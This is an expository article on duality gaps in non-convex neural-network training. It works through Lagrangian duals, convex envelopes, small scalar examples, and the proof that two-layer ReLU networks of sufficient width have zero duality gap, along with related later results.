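# Duality gaps in non-convex neural-network training: when the convex bidual is tight and when it is not

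## What a duality gap is, and what the bidual of a training problem looks like

The duality gap of a minimisation problem is the difference between its optimal value and the best lower bound given by a companion problem, the Lagrangian dual. The dual is always convex, so any local optimum of it is also a global optimum. Training a neural network is not convex, and one cannot tell from a trained network alone whether a better one exists. When the gap is zero, the dual has the same optimal value as the training problem. When the gap is positive, the dual still gives a lower bound on the training objective, but no network attains it. Two-layer networks with enough neurons have no gap, while many networks with three or more layers do. This difference comes partly from the networks themselves and partly from how the training problem is formulated.

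### The training problem

A training set consists of n examples. Stack the inputs as the rows of a data matrix X and the labels as a vector y. A network with weights θ maps X to a vector of n outputs, f(X; θ), and a loss function ℓ measures how far the outputs lie from the labels. The squared loss, half the sum of the squared errors, is the usual choice, and like the other common losses it is convex as a function of the outputs. Training with weight decay means solving

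minimise over θ: ℓ(f(X; θ), y) + (β/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all weights and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. This is the primal problem, and P stands both for the problem and for its optimal value.

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, studied two-layer networks with squared loss. Hidden neuron j multiplies the input by a weight vector uⱼ, applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight αⱼ. The network's outputs on the data matrix X are then Σⱼ (Xuⱼ)₊αⱼ, where the subscript plus denotes the ReLU. The ReLU and the product of uⱼ and αⱼ both make the training problem non-convex. Even without the ReLU, when the network computes only a linear function, the product makes the problem non-convex in the weights.

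As β shrinks towards zero, the training problem reduces to finding the smallest-norm weights that fit the data perfectly: minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to f(X; θ) = y. The optimal value of this minimum-norm problem is the limit of P/β. Wang, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap*, state most of their results for this problem, which is easier to work by hand than the penalised one. For networks with one hidden layer and a broad class of losses, Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, proved that the optimal weights stay bounded as the penalty vanishes and can accumulate only at optimal weights of smallest norm.

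For any vector of outputs z, let R(z) be the smallest value of ½‖θ‖² among networks that produce z on the training data, or infinity if no network does. R is called the representation cost. The training problem is then to minimise ℓ(z, y) + βR(z) over z, and the optimal value of the minimum-norm problem is R(y). The loss is convex in z, so any non-convexity in the training problem comes from R.

The worked examples use two inputs, 1 and −1, with labels 1 and −1, so the data lie on the line y = x. The networks have no bias terms (constants added before the activation). A linear network with one neuron per layer fits the data if and only if the product of its weights is 1. A ReLU network needs at least two neurons in every hidden layer to fit the data. If a hidden layer has only one ReLU neuron, it outputs a nonnegative number, which the later layers can only multiply by a fixed factor because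 they have no biases. The network's outputs at the two inputs therefore cannot have opposite signs.

### Lagrangian, dual, bidual

Take the minimum-norm problem. Lagrange's device is to drop the constraint and to charge for violations instead:

L(θ, λ) = ½‖θ‖² + λᵀ(y − f(X; θ))

The vector λ holds one multiplier for each training example. If the network misfits any example, some choice of λ makes the Lagrangian arbitrarily large, so P is the minimum over θ of the maximum over λ of the Lagrangian. Swapping the minimum and maximum gives the dual problem D, the maximum over λ of the minimum over θ.

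D never exceeds P, a property called weak duality. For a network that fits the labels, the second term of L is zero, so L equals that network's objective value. The minimum of L over all networks therefore cannot exceed P, the minimum objective value among networks that fit the labels. The duality gap is P − D, and strong duality means that the gap is zero.

The one-line proof holds for each λ separately, so any admissible λ certifies a lower bound, even if the dual has not been solved. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) uses this to obtain guaranteed bounds on mathematical constants. Pilanci and Ergen point out that, in training, the dual bounds how far a network found by backpropagation can be from the optimum.

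The dual problem is convex even when the primal is not. For a fixed network, the Lagrangian L is an affine function of the multipliers λ. The dual function is the minimum of these affine functions over all networks, so it is concave, and maximising a concave function is a convex problem. This argument does not depend on the use of ReLUs, the network's depth or the data.

The dual has its own dual, the bidual, which is again a minimisation and can be described without multipliers. Let R(z) be the smallest objective value among networks with outputs z. The inner minimum of L over networks then equals the minimum over z of R(z) + λᵀ(y − z). This is the height at y of the highest plane with slope λ that nowhere rises above the graph of R. Maximising over λ covers every slope, so D is the greatest height at y of any plane that nowhere rises above the graph.

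Do this at every point and the planes together trace out the convex envelope of R, the largest convex function lying nowhere above it (strictly, the largest closed one, a distinction that matters only at the edge of the region where the envelope is finite). Kerdreux, Colin and d'Aspremont (2017), in *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem*, define the envelope in this way, for a general class of problems with separable objectives and linear constraints, and recall a theorem that the original problem and its convexified version have the same dual. Write env R for the envelope. For the minimum-norm problem D = env R(y), and the gap is R(y) − env R(y). For training with weight decay the bidual is

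minimise over z: ℓ(z, y) + β env R(z)

in which the loss stays as it was, being convex already. The bidual is tight when its optimal value equals P. Under mild regularity conditions, which the squared loss meets, the bidual and the dual have the same value. Without them, as *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) notes, the convexified problem can have a larger value than the dual.

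An envelope may equal the original function at some points and not at others. *DualHash* (Li, Wang and Cui, 2026) gives the example of the W-shaped penalty ||t| − 1|, which image-retrieval systems use to push outputs towards 1 or −1. Its envelope equals the penalty where |t| ≥ 1 and is zero in between, so at t = 0 the penalty is 1 and the envelope is 0. By analogy, one network architecture can have a gap for some labels and none for others.

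A mixture combines several networks in proportions that add up to 1, averaging both their outputs and their costs. The envelope env R(y) is the lowest average cost, or the limit of such costs, over all mixtures whose average output is y. The bidual of a training problem is therefore itself a kind of training problem, for a weighted sum of networks. For two layers, Pilanci and Ergen write it as a network with a continuum of hidden neurons, penalised by the total size of its output weights. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues arrive at a parallel network, a sum of separate sub-networks (branches) that share only the input and the output. The bidual is tight if mixing does not lower the cost. With two layers and enough neurons, it does not, because adding neurons is already a way of mixing. A standard network of three or more layers, in which every layer feeds the whole of the next, cannot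 reproduce a mixture so easily.

### Two weights, then three

A two-layer linear network with one neuron per layer fits the two-point data set when its weights u and v satisfy uv = 1. The minimum-norm problem is to minimise (u² + v²)/2 subject to uv = 1. Both examples give this same constraint, so one Lagrange multiplier is enough.

The square (u − v)² is never negative, so (u² + v²)/2 ≥ uv = 1, and u = v = 1 reaches that value. Hence P = 1. The Lagrangian is

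(u² + v²)/2 + λ(1 − uv)

If |λ| ≤ 1, the term λuv never exceeds (u² + v²)/2, so the Lagrangian has its minimum value, λ, at u = v = 0. If |λ| > 1, taking u = s and v = s or −s, with the sign that makes λuv positive, gives a Lagrangian of λ + (1 − |λ|)s², which decreases without bound as s grows. The dual problem therefore maximises λ over the interval from −1 to 1, which gives D = 1. There is no gap because the representation cost, R(z) = |z|, is already convex and so equals its convex envelope.

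*A survey of hidden convex optimization* (Xia, 2019) shows that minimising any quadratic function under a single quadratic constraint has zero duality gap, even when the problem is non-convex, provided that the constraint function takes values both above and below the required one, as uv does here. The dual can also bound how far a trained network is from optimal. Suppose training stops at u = 1.25, v = 0.8, which fits the data with an objective value of about 1.10. Setting the multiplier to λ = 0.9 gives a lower bound of 0.9 for every network that fits the data, so we can tell without knowing the optimum that this network is within about 0.2 of the best.

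Add a layer. The problem is now to minimise (u² + v² + w²)/2 subject to uvw = 1. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, u² + v² + w² ≥ 3(uvw)^(2/3) = 3, with equality at u = v = w = 1, so P = 3/2. The Lagrangian is

(u² + v² + w²)/2 + λ(1 − uvw)

If λ is non-zero and all three weights have size s, with signs chosen so that λuvw is positive, the Lagrangian is λ + (3/2)s² − |λ|s³. However small λ is, the cubic term dominates for large s, so the minimum over the weights is minus infinity. When λ = 0, the minimum is 0. So D = 0, and the gap is 3/2, equal to P.

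The representation cost is now R(z) = (3/2)|z|^(2/3), so the cost per unit of output falls as the output grows. A mixture that gives weight 1/8 to a network with output 8 and the rest to the zero network has an average output of 1. Since R(8) = 6, its average cost is 0.75, half of P. With output 1,000 and weight 1/1,000 the average cost is 0.15, and with output one million and weight one in a million it is 0.015. Larger outputs bring the average as close to zero as we like, so the envelope of R is zero everywhere.

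The same argument applies with more than one neuron per layer. Doubling every weight multiplies the penalty by four. In a network without biases, it multiplies the output by four with two layers, by eight with three and by sixteen with four. From three layers on, the output grows faster than the penalty, with or without ReLUs, so the dual of the minimum-norm problem as it stands has the value 0 for any labels that the network can fit. With the squared loss, the dual of the weight-decay problem is also 0, which is a trivial bound because neither the loss nor the penalty is ever negative.

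### A gap belongs to a formulation

If that were the end of the matter, every deep network would have a useless dual. But nobody has to dualise the three-weight problem in that form. Wang and colleagues first move the early layers out of the objective. For an L-layer network they put a cap t, the norm budget, on the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of each of the first L − 2 weight matrices, and rewrite the minimum-norm problem as

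P = minimum over t > 0 of (L − 2)t²/2 + P(t)

where P(t) is the smallest cost of the last two layers under that cap. They then take the dual of P(t), for each t separately.

For three weights, P(t) is the minimum of (v² + w²)/2 subject to uvw = 1 and |u| ≤ t. Since vw must equal 1/u, the objective is at least 1/|u|, which is smallest at |u| = t, so P(t) = 1/t. For the dual, put a multiplier on uvw = 1 only and keep |u| ≤ t as a constraint. For fixed u, the Lagrangian (v² + w²)/2 + λ(1 − uvw) is that of the two-weight problem with λu in place of λ, so its minimum over v and w is λ if |λu| ≤ 1 and minus infinity otherwise. The minimum must be finite for every |u| ≤ t, so λ can be at most 1/t. Hence D(t) = 1/t = P(t), and there is no duality gap. Minimising t²/2 + 1/t over t gives t = 1 and the value 3/2, which is the P of the uncapped problem.

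Both steps are necessary. If we keep the cap but leave u²/2 in the objective, then at t = 1 the primal value is 3/2 while the dual value is only 1, because the Lagrangian reaches its minimum at u = v = w = 0, where the u² term contributes nothing. Wang and colleagues give the same reason in general, that early-layer weights in the objective are an obstacle to a non-trivial dual. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) adds that once the penalty falls only on the output layer, training with any fixed hidden features amounts to fitting an ordinary regularised linear model, and only the choice of features remains non-convex. In the two-weight problem, the corresponding step (capping |u| at 1 and minimising |v| instead) leaves both the primal and dual values at 1, so rescaling is optional for two layers.

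Besides capping, a change of variables closes the gap. Flipping the signs of two weights changes neither the product nor the cost, so we can take u, v and w to be positive and use their logarithms a, b and c as variables. The problem is then to minimise (e^(2a) + e^(2b) + e^(2c))/2 subject to a + b + c = 0. This problem is convex, and its dual value is 3/2. Xia lists this transformation under geometric programming. It does not extend to wider networks, because their outputs are sums of products with mixed signs, and logarithms do not simplify sums.

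The same survey gives examples where adding a redundant constraint to the primal problem changes the dual. In one, minimising a certain quadratic function over square matrices X with XᵀX = I can leave a positive gap. Every such matrix also satisfies XXᵀ = I, so adding that condition rules out no solution, but it closes the gap. The extra constraint adds multipliers to the dual, which gives it more variables to maximise over and so can raise its optimal value.

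The claim that three-layer networks have a duality gap is therefore incomplete until it specifies which constraints carry multipliers and which rescaling is applied first. For three scalar weights, the gap is 3/2 or zero depending on these choices. The gap that Wang and colleagues prove for standard linear networks is between P(t) and D(t), so it persists after the rescaling, and it appears once the weights are matrices. Their result concerns only this particular dual.

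### Equal values, attained optima, easy problems

A zero duality gap does not guarantee that we can train a network to optimality, though people often read it that way. That reading combines three claims, each of which can hold without the others.

Strong duality means that P = D, but it does not guarantee that any network attains the optimal value. With weight decay and finitely many examples, a best network exists because the objective is continuous and grows without limit as the weights grow. Without the penalty, a best network may not exist. Martinet and Bungert construct a target function for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, of widths 4 and 6, under a loss that compares both the values and the slopes of the network with those of the target over a region. The loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, and the weights diverge along every sequence of networks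 whose loss approaches zero. The dual value is also zero, because the loss cannot be negative and the multiplier λ = 0 therefore gives a lower bound of zero. So P = D even though no optimal network exists. They leave open whether learning problems with finitely many data points always have solutions. In the uncapped three-weight problem, by contrast, the weights (1, 1, 1) attain P and the multiplier 0 attains D, but the two values differ by 3/2.

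A convex problem can still be hard to solve. Xia notes that evaluating a convex function can be NP-hard, as it is for most induced matrix norms, and that general quadratic problems with binary variables, which are very hard, can be rewritten as convex programs over a cone in which membership is intractable to test. The dual of a training problem has a milder form of this difficulty. For a two-layer ReLU network, the dual has only n variables but a constraint for every possible hidden neuron. The multiplier vector v must satisfy |vᵀ(Xu)₊| ≤ β for all weight vectors u of length at most 1. Checking a single candidate v requires finding the u that maximizes the left-hand side, which is a non-convex problem. For deeper parallel networks, the search runs over all the weights of a branch, and Wang and colleagues concede that it can be challenging in practice.

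A problem with a positive duality gap can still be easy to solve. For deep linear networks, Wang and colleagues give a closed form for the optimal weights of the minimum-norm problem in the same cases where they prove that the gap is positive. The dual of the three-weight problem gives no information, but the inequality of means solves the problem in one line.

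## The proof that wide enough two-layer ReLU networks have no gap

Pilanci and Ergen proved that a two-layer ReLU training problem and its dual have the same optimal value once the hidden layer is wide enough, and n neurons are always enough. They assume nothing about the inputs or the labels. Only one step in their argument, exchanging a minimum and a maximum, could introduce a gap, and the later steps show that it doesn't when the network is wide enough.

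### Moving the penalty onto the output weights

With squared loss and m hidden neurons, the training problem is

minimise over all uⱼ, αⱼ: ½‖Σⱼ (Xuⱼ)₊αⱼ − y‖² + (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²)

Multiplying one neuron's hidden weights uⱼ by a positive number γ and dividing its output weight αⱼ by γ can change the penalty but not the network's outputs, because ReLU(γz) = γ ReLU(z) for γ > 0. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the neuron's penalty ½(‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²) is at least ‖uⱼ‖·|αⱼ|, with equality when ‖uⱼ‖ = |αⱼ|. For instance, a neuron with a single hidden weight of 4 and an output weight of 1 has a penalty of 8.5, while the neuron with both weights equal to 2 computes the same function with a penalty of 4.

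An optimal network therefore balances every neuron and pays ‖uⱼ‖·|αⱼ| for it. Only the product counts, so one can give every hidden weight vector length 1 and let the output weight carry the whole size:

minimise over ‖uⱼ‖ ≤ 1 and αⱼ: ½‖Σⱼ (Xuⱼ)₊αⱼ − y‖² + β Σⱼ |αⱼ|

Allowing hidden vectors shorter than 1 makes no difference, because a shorter vector needs a larger output weight to produce the same output. The new penalty is an ℓ1 penalty, a sum of absolute values, which statisticians use to drive many coefficients to exactly zero. Pilanci and Ergen credit this rescaling to earlier work, including papers by Neyshabur and colleagues (2014) and Savarese and colleagues (2019).

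### Exchanging the minimum and the maximum

Now fix the hidden weights. What remains is an ordinary convex problem in the output weights, and its dual has the same value. To derive that dual, write r for the outputs minus the labels, treat this definition as a constraint, and attach a multiplier vector v to it. The Lagrangian is

½‖r‖² + β Σⱼ |αⱼ| + vᵀ(r + y − Σⱼ (Xuⱼ)₊αⱼ)

Minimising over r gives r = −v and leaves −½‖v‖² + vᵀy, which equals −½‖v − y‖² + ½‖y‖². Each output weight appears only in β|αⱼ| − αⱼvᵀ(Xuⱼ)₊. If |vᵀ(Xuⱼ)₊| ≤ β, the minimum of this expression is zero, and otherwise it falls without limit. Hence

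P = min over ‖uⱼ‖ ≤ 1 of max over v: −½‖v − y‖² + ½‖y‖², subject to |vᵀ(Xuⱼ)₊| ≤ β for j = 1, …, m

So far everything is exact. Exchanging the minimum and the maximum gives the dual:

D = max over v: −½‖v − y‖² + ½‖y‖², subject to |vᵀ(Xu)₊| ≤ β for every u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1

Before the exchange, v has to satisfy only the constraints of the m neurons in the network, but afterwards it has to satisfy those of every possible neuron, so D cannot exceed P. D also does not depend on the width m, whereas P falls or stays level as m grows. The remaining question is whether P reaches D when m is large enough.

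Since r = −v, the optimal v is the vector of residuals, the labels minus the outputs. This gives a test for global optimality of any network whose output weights are optimal for its hidden weights. If no neuron of unit length, inside or outside the network, has an inner product with the network's residuals larger than β in absolute value, then the residuals satisfy every constraint of the dual and the dual value there equals the network's objective, so no network of any width does better.

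### An infinitely wide network

The dual has infinitely many constraints, so its own dual needs infinitely many multipliers, one for each point u of the unit ball. A signed measure μ on the ball collects them. It assigns a positive or negative amount of output weight to each region of the ball, and its total variation, ‖μ‖, is the total amount with signs ignored. The bidual is

P∞ = min over μ: ½‖∫(Xu)₊ dμ(u) − y‖² + β‖μ‖

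This is the training problem of a network with a continuum of hidden neurons. It is convex because the outputs depend linearly on μ. A finite network corresponds to a measure concentrated on m points, with mass αⱼ at uⱼ and total variation Σⱼ |αⱼ|. Finite networks are among the candidates, so P∞ cannot exceed P at any width.

D and P∞ are the optimal values of two convex problems, but in infinite dimensions convexity alone does not guarantee that they are equal. To prove equality, Pilanci and Ergen use a theorem of Shapiro (2009) on problems with infinitely many constraints. Its conditions hold here because v = 0 strictly satisfies every constraint whenever β > 0, and because an optimal v exists, namely the point nearest to y in a closed convex set.

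The measure problem does not restrict how far hidden neurons can move from their random starting values. This differs from the neural tangent kernel, the best-known theory of infinitely wide networks, in which they barely move during training. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes the measure as a "width-agnostic relaxation", which covers all finite widths at once, and points out that its optimal solutions are concentrated on finitely many points.

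### Carathéodory's theorem

A network's outputs on the training data form a vector with n entries, however many neurons it has. For an infinitely wide network, this vector divided by the total variation of the network's measure lies in the convex hull of the set of all vectors (Xu)₊ and −(Xu)₊ with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. Carathéodory's theorem states that any point in the convex hull of a set in n-dimensional space is a weighted average of at most n + 1 points of the set. A network with at most n + 1 neurons can therefore produce the same outputs with the same objective value, so P equals P∞, and hence D, at width n + 1.

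The following argument removes the extra neuron. Take a network in the rescaled form with more than n active neurons. Neuron j contributes |αⱼ|rⱼ to the output, where rⱼ = sign(αⱼ)(Xuⱼ)₊. More than n vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so some numbers cⱼ, not all zero, satisfy Σⱼ cⱼrⱼ = 0. Reverse all their signs if necessary, so that Σⱼ cⱼ ≤ 0. Now add t·cⱼ to each |αⱼ| and let t grow from zero. The outputs do not change and the penalty does not rise. At least one cⱼ is negative, so some output weight eventually reaches zero. Delete that neuron and repeat until at most n are left.

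Pilanci and Ergen give the bound as n in one place and n + 1 in another, and the pruning argument justifies n. Their critical width m* is the number of neurons in the smallest optimal solution of the measure problem. The gap is zero for m ≥ m* and positive for m < m*. If a network with fewer than m* neurons attained the value D, it would be a smaller optimal solution of the measure problem, which contradicts the definition of m*.

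Pruning also gives a direct proof in terms of the representation cost R. Take two networks with n neurons each and put them side by side, with the output weights of one multiplied by 1/4 and those of the other by 3/4. The combined network produces the weighted average of the two output vectors at the weighted average of the two costs. It has 2n neurons, but pruning brings it back to n without raising the cost. The cost of an average therefore never exceeds the average of the costs, so R is convex at width n or more. It is then its own convex envelope, and the bidual is tight. (R is also closed, because the hidden weights range over a closed and bounded set.)

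### The rectified ellipsoid

As β shrinks to zero, the argument has a simple geometric interpretation. The matrix X maps the unit ball of hidden weights to a solid ellipsoid in the n-dimensional space of outputs. The ReLU then replaces negative coordinates with zero, turning the ellipsoid into a set Q, called the rectified ellipsoid, which is usually not convex. Output weights can be negative, so if their absolute values add up to s, the network's vector of outputs lies in s times the convex hull of Q and −Q.

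The minimum norm at which a wide enough network fits the labels is therefore the smallest factor by which one must scale the hull for it to contain y. As a function of y, this factor is called the gauge of the hull, and Pilanci and Ergen name it the neural gauge. The dual problem maximises yᵀv over the polar, which is the set of all v whose inner product with every point of Q lies between −1 and 1. Each such v defines a slab that contains the hull. An optimal v gives a slab with a face that touches the hull where the ray from the origin towards y leaves it.

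For the two-point data set, X sends a hidden weight u between −1 and 1 to the pair (u, −u), so the ellipsoid degenerates to a line segment. The ReLU folds this segment into two pieces, one from the origin to (1, 0) and one from the origin to (0, 1). These pieces and their mirror images form a cross, whose convex hull is the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 1. The diamond has to double in size to reach the label vector (1, −1), so the minimum norm is 2. The polar is the square |v₁| ≤ 1, |v₂| ≤ 1, and the largest value of v₁ − v₂ on it is also 2. The minimum norm for the linear network was only 1, because one linear neuron fits both labels.

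### Two points with penalty 0.1

Now train on the same data with squared loss and β = 0.1. At width 2, one neuron can handle the input 1 and the other the input −1, and producing the outputs z₁ and z₂ costs |z₁| + |z₂|. The training problem becomes

minimise ½(z₁ − 1)² + ½(z₂ + 1)² + 0.1(|z₁| + |z₂|)

The solution is z₁ = 0.9 and z₂ = −0.9. The errors contribute 0.01 and the penalty 0.18, so P = 0.19. In the original form, one neuron has both weights equal to √0.9 and the other has both equal to −√0.9.

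In the dual, the constraints for the infinitely many neurons reduce to |v₁| ≤ 0.1 and |v₂| ≤ 0.1. The best choice is v = (0.1, −0.1), which is the residual vector of the network above. It gives a dual value of −½(0.81 + 0.81) + 1 = 0.19, so there is no gap.

At width 1 the network can respond to only one of the two inputs. Its best outputs are 0.9 on that input and 0 on the other, so the objective is 0.005 + 0.5 + 0.09 = 0.595. The dual value is still 0.19, so the gap is 0.405. If the neuron responds to the input 1, the residuals are (0.1, −1), and the second entry is ten times as large in magnitude as its constraint allows. That constraint comes from neurons with negative hidden weights, which this network lacks.

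For any β up to 1, the same calculation gives a value of 2β − β² at width 2 and a gap of ½(1 − β)² at width 1. The gap shrinks as β grows, and for β ≥ 1 the zero network is optimal and there is no gap at any width. The critical width therefore depends on the penalty as well as the data. In this example it is 2 for β below 1, which equals the bound n.

### Below and above the bound n

Fewer than n neurons are often enough. *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) gives an example with inputs −√3 and √3, both labelled 1, and neurons whose biases are also penalized. With β = 0.1, one neuron attains the dual value of 0.0975. Neurons whose hidden weights and bias together have length 1 can produce the output pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), which lie on a single line. Fitting both points with one neuron therefore gives the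 same objective value as using a separate neuron for each.

The tied networks are both globally optimal but compute different functions. The single neuron outputs 0.95 everywhere. The pair also outputs 0.95 at both training inputs, but it outputs 0.475 at x = 0. The dual cannot distinguish between the two networks.

Kim and colleagues also describe how the set of optimal networks changes above the critical width m*, for any strictly convex loss. They define a second threshold, M*, roughly the largest number of neurons that an optimal network can have while their output vectors on the training data remain linearly independent. At width m* there are only finitely many optimal networks. At width m* + 1, some of them form continuous families, because an optimal neuron can split into two. Once the width reaches the smaller of m* + M* and n + 1, a continuous path of optimal networks joins any two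 of them. In the two-point data set with penalty 0.1, both thresholds are 2. At width 2 there are two optimal networks, which differ only in the order of their neurons. At width 3 all optimal networks form one connected set.

They report, citing Haeffele and Vidal (2017), that from width n + 1 every local minimum is global, and that a path along which the objective never rises leads from any network to a global optimum. The claim about local minima, if read literally, is false for the two-point data. If three neurons all have positive hidden weights, the network outputs zero on the input −1, and so does every nearby network. The best networks of this kind are therefore local minima with an objective of 0.595, while the global minimum is 0.19. The path still exists. The objective stays at 0.595 while two of the neurons shrink to zero and the third takes over their output. One of the two idle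 neurons then acquires negative weights, and the objective falls to 0.19. So a gradient method can still stop on a plateau in a network wide enough to have no gap.

### What each condition contributes

Besides width, the proof needs a convex loss, an activation whose output scales by the same positive factor as its input, and a penalty that grows at the same rate as the network's outputs. The proof uses each condition for a different purpose, and small changes to the two-point problem show what goes wrong without it.

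In a two-layer ReLU network, scaling the weights multiplies the outputs and the weight-decay penalty by the same factor, so the penalty needed to produce outputs is proportional to their size. At depth L, balancing the weights turns weight decay into a penalty on the output weights raised to the power 2/L, as Wang and colleagues derive for parallel networks, and this exponent equals 1 only when L = 2. Two layers alone do not guarantee a zero gap. If each ReLU's output is squared, doubling the weights multiplies the outputs by eight but the penalty by only four, so large outputs need less penalty relative to their size. On the two-point data with β = 0.1, the training problem for this squared-ReLU network has value 0.185 at every width from 2 on, while its dual has value 0, for the same reason as in the three-weight problem.

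The opposite mismatch causes a different failure. If the network keeps the ordinary ReLU but the penalty uses the fourth powers of the weights instead of their squares, a balanced neuron with output z has penalty z². Splitting that output equally among k copies reduces the total penalty to z²/k. The penalty for any output therefore tends to zero as the width grows, and no finite network attains the infinite-width value.

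The ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that a positive factor passes through it, and this property turns weight decay into an ℓ1 penalty. Tanh lacks this property. It is close to the identity for small inputs and flattens out for large ones, so small neurons are more efficient than large ones. One tanh neuron can fit the two-point data with a minimum norm of about 1.36, while a hundred equal neurons can fit it with a norm of about 1.003. Since |tanh u| is smaller than |u| for every nonzero u, every finite network that fits the data has a norm greater than the infinite-width value of 1, so there is no critical width.

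The proof uses the homogeneity of ReLU only in the rescaling step, which is needed only for weight decay. The exchange, the measure problem and Carathéodory's theorem require only that a neuron's output depends continuously on its hidden weights and that these weights stay within a closed and bounded set. Training a tanh network with capped hidden weights and an ℓ1 penalty on the output weights therefore also has no gap at width n or more.

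The convexity of the loss matters because the bidual replaces every non-convex part of the objective with its convex envelope. Suppose we cap the loss on each example at ½ to limit the influence of outliers. For the two-point data, the optimal network stays the same and P is still 0.19. But a function that never exceeds ½ has a flat convex envelope, which here is zero everywhere. Fitting the labels therefore no longer lowers the bidual's objective, and its value is 0. Pilanci and Ergen prove the same theorem for convex losses other than the squared one, since only the objective of the dual changes and not its constraints.

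### What was known before 2020

Pilanci and Ergen cite convex treatments of neural networks by Bengio and colleagues (2006) and Bach (2017), which optimise over infinitely wide networks. They rely on Rosset and colleagues (2007), who studied ℓ1 penalties in infinite-dimensional feature spaces, to show that the measure problem has solutions with finitely many neurons. Bach pointed out that although the infinite-width solution can be built neuron by neuron, finding the best neuron to add is itself a non-convex problem with no known efficient algorithm.

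Most of the ingredients of strong duality were therefore known before 2020: the rescaling, the convex problem over measures and the bound on the number of neurons. Pilanci and Ergen's contribution to the duality argument was to combine these into a statement about ordinary finite networks trained with weight decay, with an explicit dual and a critical width determined by the data. Their larger contribution is a second proof, which replaces the infinitely many constraints with finitely many and yields a convex program that a standard solver can handle.

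### Several outputs

*Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* (Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to networks with c outputs, such as classifiers with one output per class. The labels now form a matrix Y with n rows and c columns, and each neuron has a vector of c output weights. Rescaling turns weight decay into β times the sum of the lengths of these vectors. The dual variable becomes a matrix Z of the same shape as Y, and the constraint for a neuron u becomes ‖Zᵀ(Xu)₊‖ ≤ β, with a vector length replacing the absolute value in the single-output problem.

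Strong duality again holds above a critical width, which is at most nc + 1. The argument is the same as before, except that the outputs now lie in a space of nc dimensions. Pruning lowers the bound to nc here too. The critical width can be well below these bounds. Suppose the input 1 has the label (1, 0) and the input −1 has the label (0, 1), as in two-class classification. With β = 0.1, P and D are again both 0.19, and two neurons are enough, while nc + 1 is five.

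The penalty in the bidual changes form. Each neuron contributes a rank-one matrix, the product of its outputs and its output weights, so the bidual penalizes a sum of rank-one matrices. For a linear network with the identity matrix as input, the smallest penalty over all ways of writing a matrix as such a sum is its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. The ReLU restricts which rank-one matrices are available, so Sahiner and colleagues obtain a constrained version of the nuclear norm. They also prove that the network's training problem is equivalent to a copositive program, a type of convex problem that is NP-hard in general.

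### The same duality between functions

Later work restates the theorem in terms of functions rather than networks. *Duality for Neural Networks through Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (Spek, Heeringa and colleagues, 2022) centers on the space of all functions that an infinitely wide two-layer network can represent. The norm of a function in this space is the smallest total variation of any measure that produces it. This norm equals the variation norm in Bach's work, and for suitable choices of the neuron function it gives the Barron norm, which E and colleagues introduced to measure how large an infinitely wide network's weights need to be.

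Spek and colleagues prove that this space is the dual of a second space, whose members are functions of a neuron's weights rather than of the data. Each member is the average of a neuron's response over a signed distribution of data points, and its norm is its largest absolute value over all neurons. In a training problem with n examples, the distribution places mass vᵢ on the i-th input, which gives the function vᵀ(Xu)₊ of u. The infinitely many constraints of the dual problem together require the norm of this function to be at most β.

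This account covers activations without positive homogeneity, for which each neuron contributes |a|(1 + ‖w‖₁ + |b|) to the norm, where a is the output weight, w the input weights and b the bias. For the ReLU, the 1 is omitted. The account also covers continuous data distributions. In that case Carathéodory's theorem gives no bound on the width, because n is infinite, so duality alone no longer yields a finite network.

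Del Grande, Brune and Carioni (2026), in *A Dual Certificate Approach to Sparsity in Infinite-Width Shallow Neural Networks*, return to finite data and strengthen the last step of the proof. By Carathéodory's theorem at least one optimal measure is a finite network, but others might spread over a continuum of neurons. The paper proves that no optimal measure does this for ReLU networks. The dual constraints keep the function η(u) = vᵀ(Xu)₊/β between −1 and 1, and an optimal measure can place mass only where η reaches one of these two limits. Among unit vectors u that switch the same training examples on, η is linear in u, and a linear function can reach its maximum on a sphere at only one point. There are finitely many such groups, so the optimal neurons come from a finite list.

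The list can be longer than n. A rough count gives at most 3ⁿ candidates, and a finer one gives on the order of nᵈ when there are more examples than input dimensions d. In the example with inputs −√3 and √3, η reaches 1 at three neurons, one that responds to both inputs and two that respond to one input each. Their output vectors are linearly dependent, which is why the optimal network is not unique. Del Grande and colleagues prove that the optimal network is unique when the output vectors at the points where η reaches its limits are linearly independent, as they are for the two-point data set.

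They also study how a weak penalty and a little label noise change the solution. If a further independence condition holds and every optimal neuron lies strictly inside its group, the number of neurons stays the same and their weights shift by an amount proportional to the penalty. The two-point data set follows this pattern exactly. In the rescaled form, adding a penalty of strength β changes the output weights from 1 and −1 to 1 − β and −(1 − β).

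## From a zero gap to a program that can be solved, and its cost

The dual in the strong duality proof has one constraint for every possible hidden neuron, and solvers cannot handle infinitely many constraints directly. Pilanci and Ergen therefore group neurons by which training examples activate them. The number of groups is finite, and within each group the ReLU acts as a linear map.

### Activation patterns

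The activation pattern of a hidden neuron records which training examples switch it on. Write pattern i as a diagonal matrix Sᵢ, with a 1 for each example that switches the neuron on and a 0 for every other example. For all weight vectors u with this pattern, (Xu)₊ = SᵢXu. These vectors are the solutions of n linear inequalities,

(2Sᵢ − I)Xu ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The diagonal of 2Sᵢ − I holds 1 for the active examples and −1 for the rest, so Xu has to be at least zero on the active examples and at most zero on the others. Each training example defines a hyperplane through the origin of weight space, and together the n hyperplanes cut that space into K convex cones, one per pattern.

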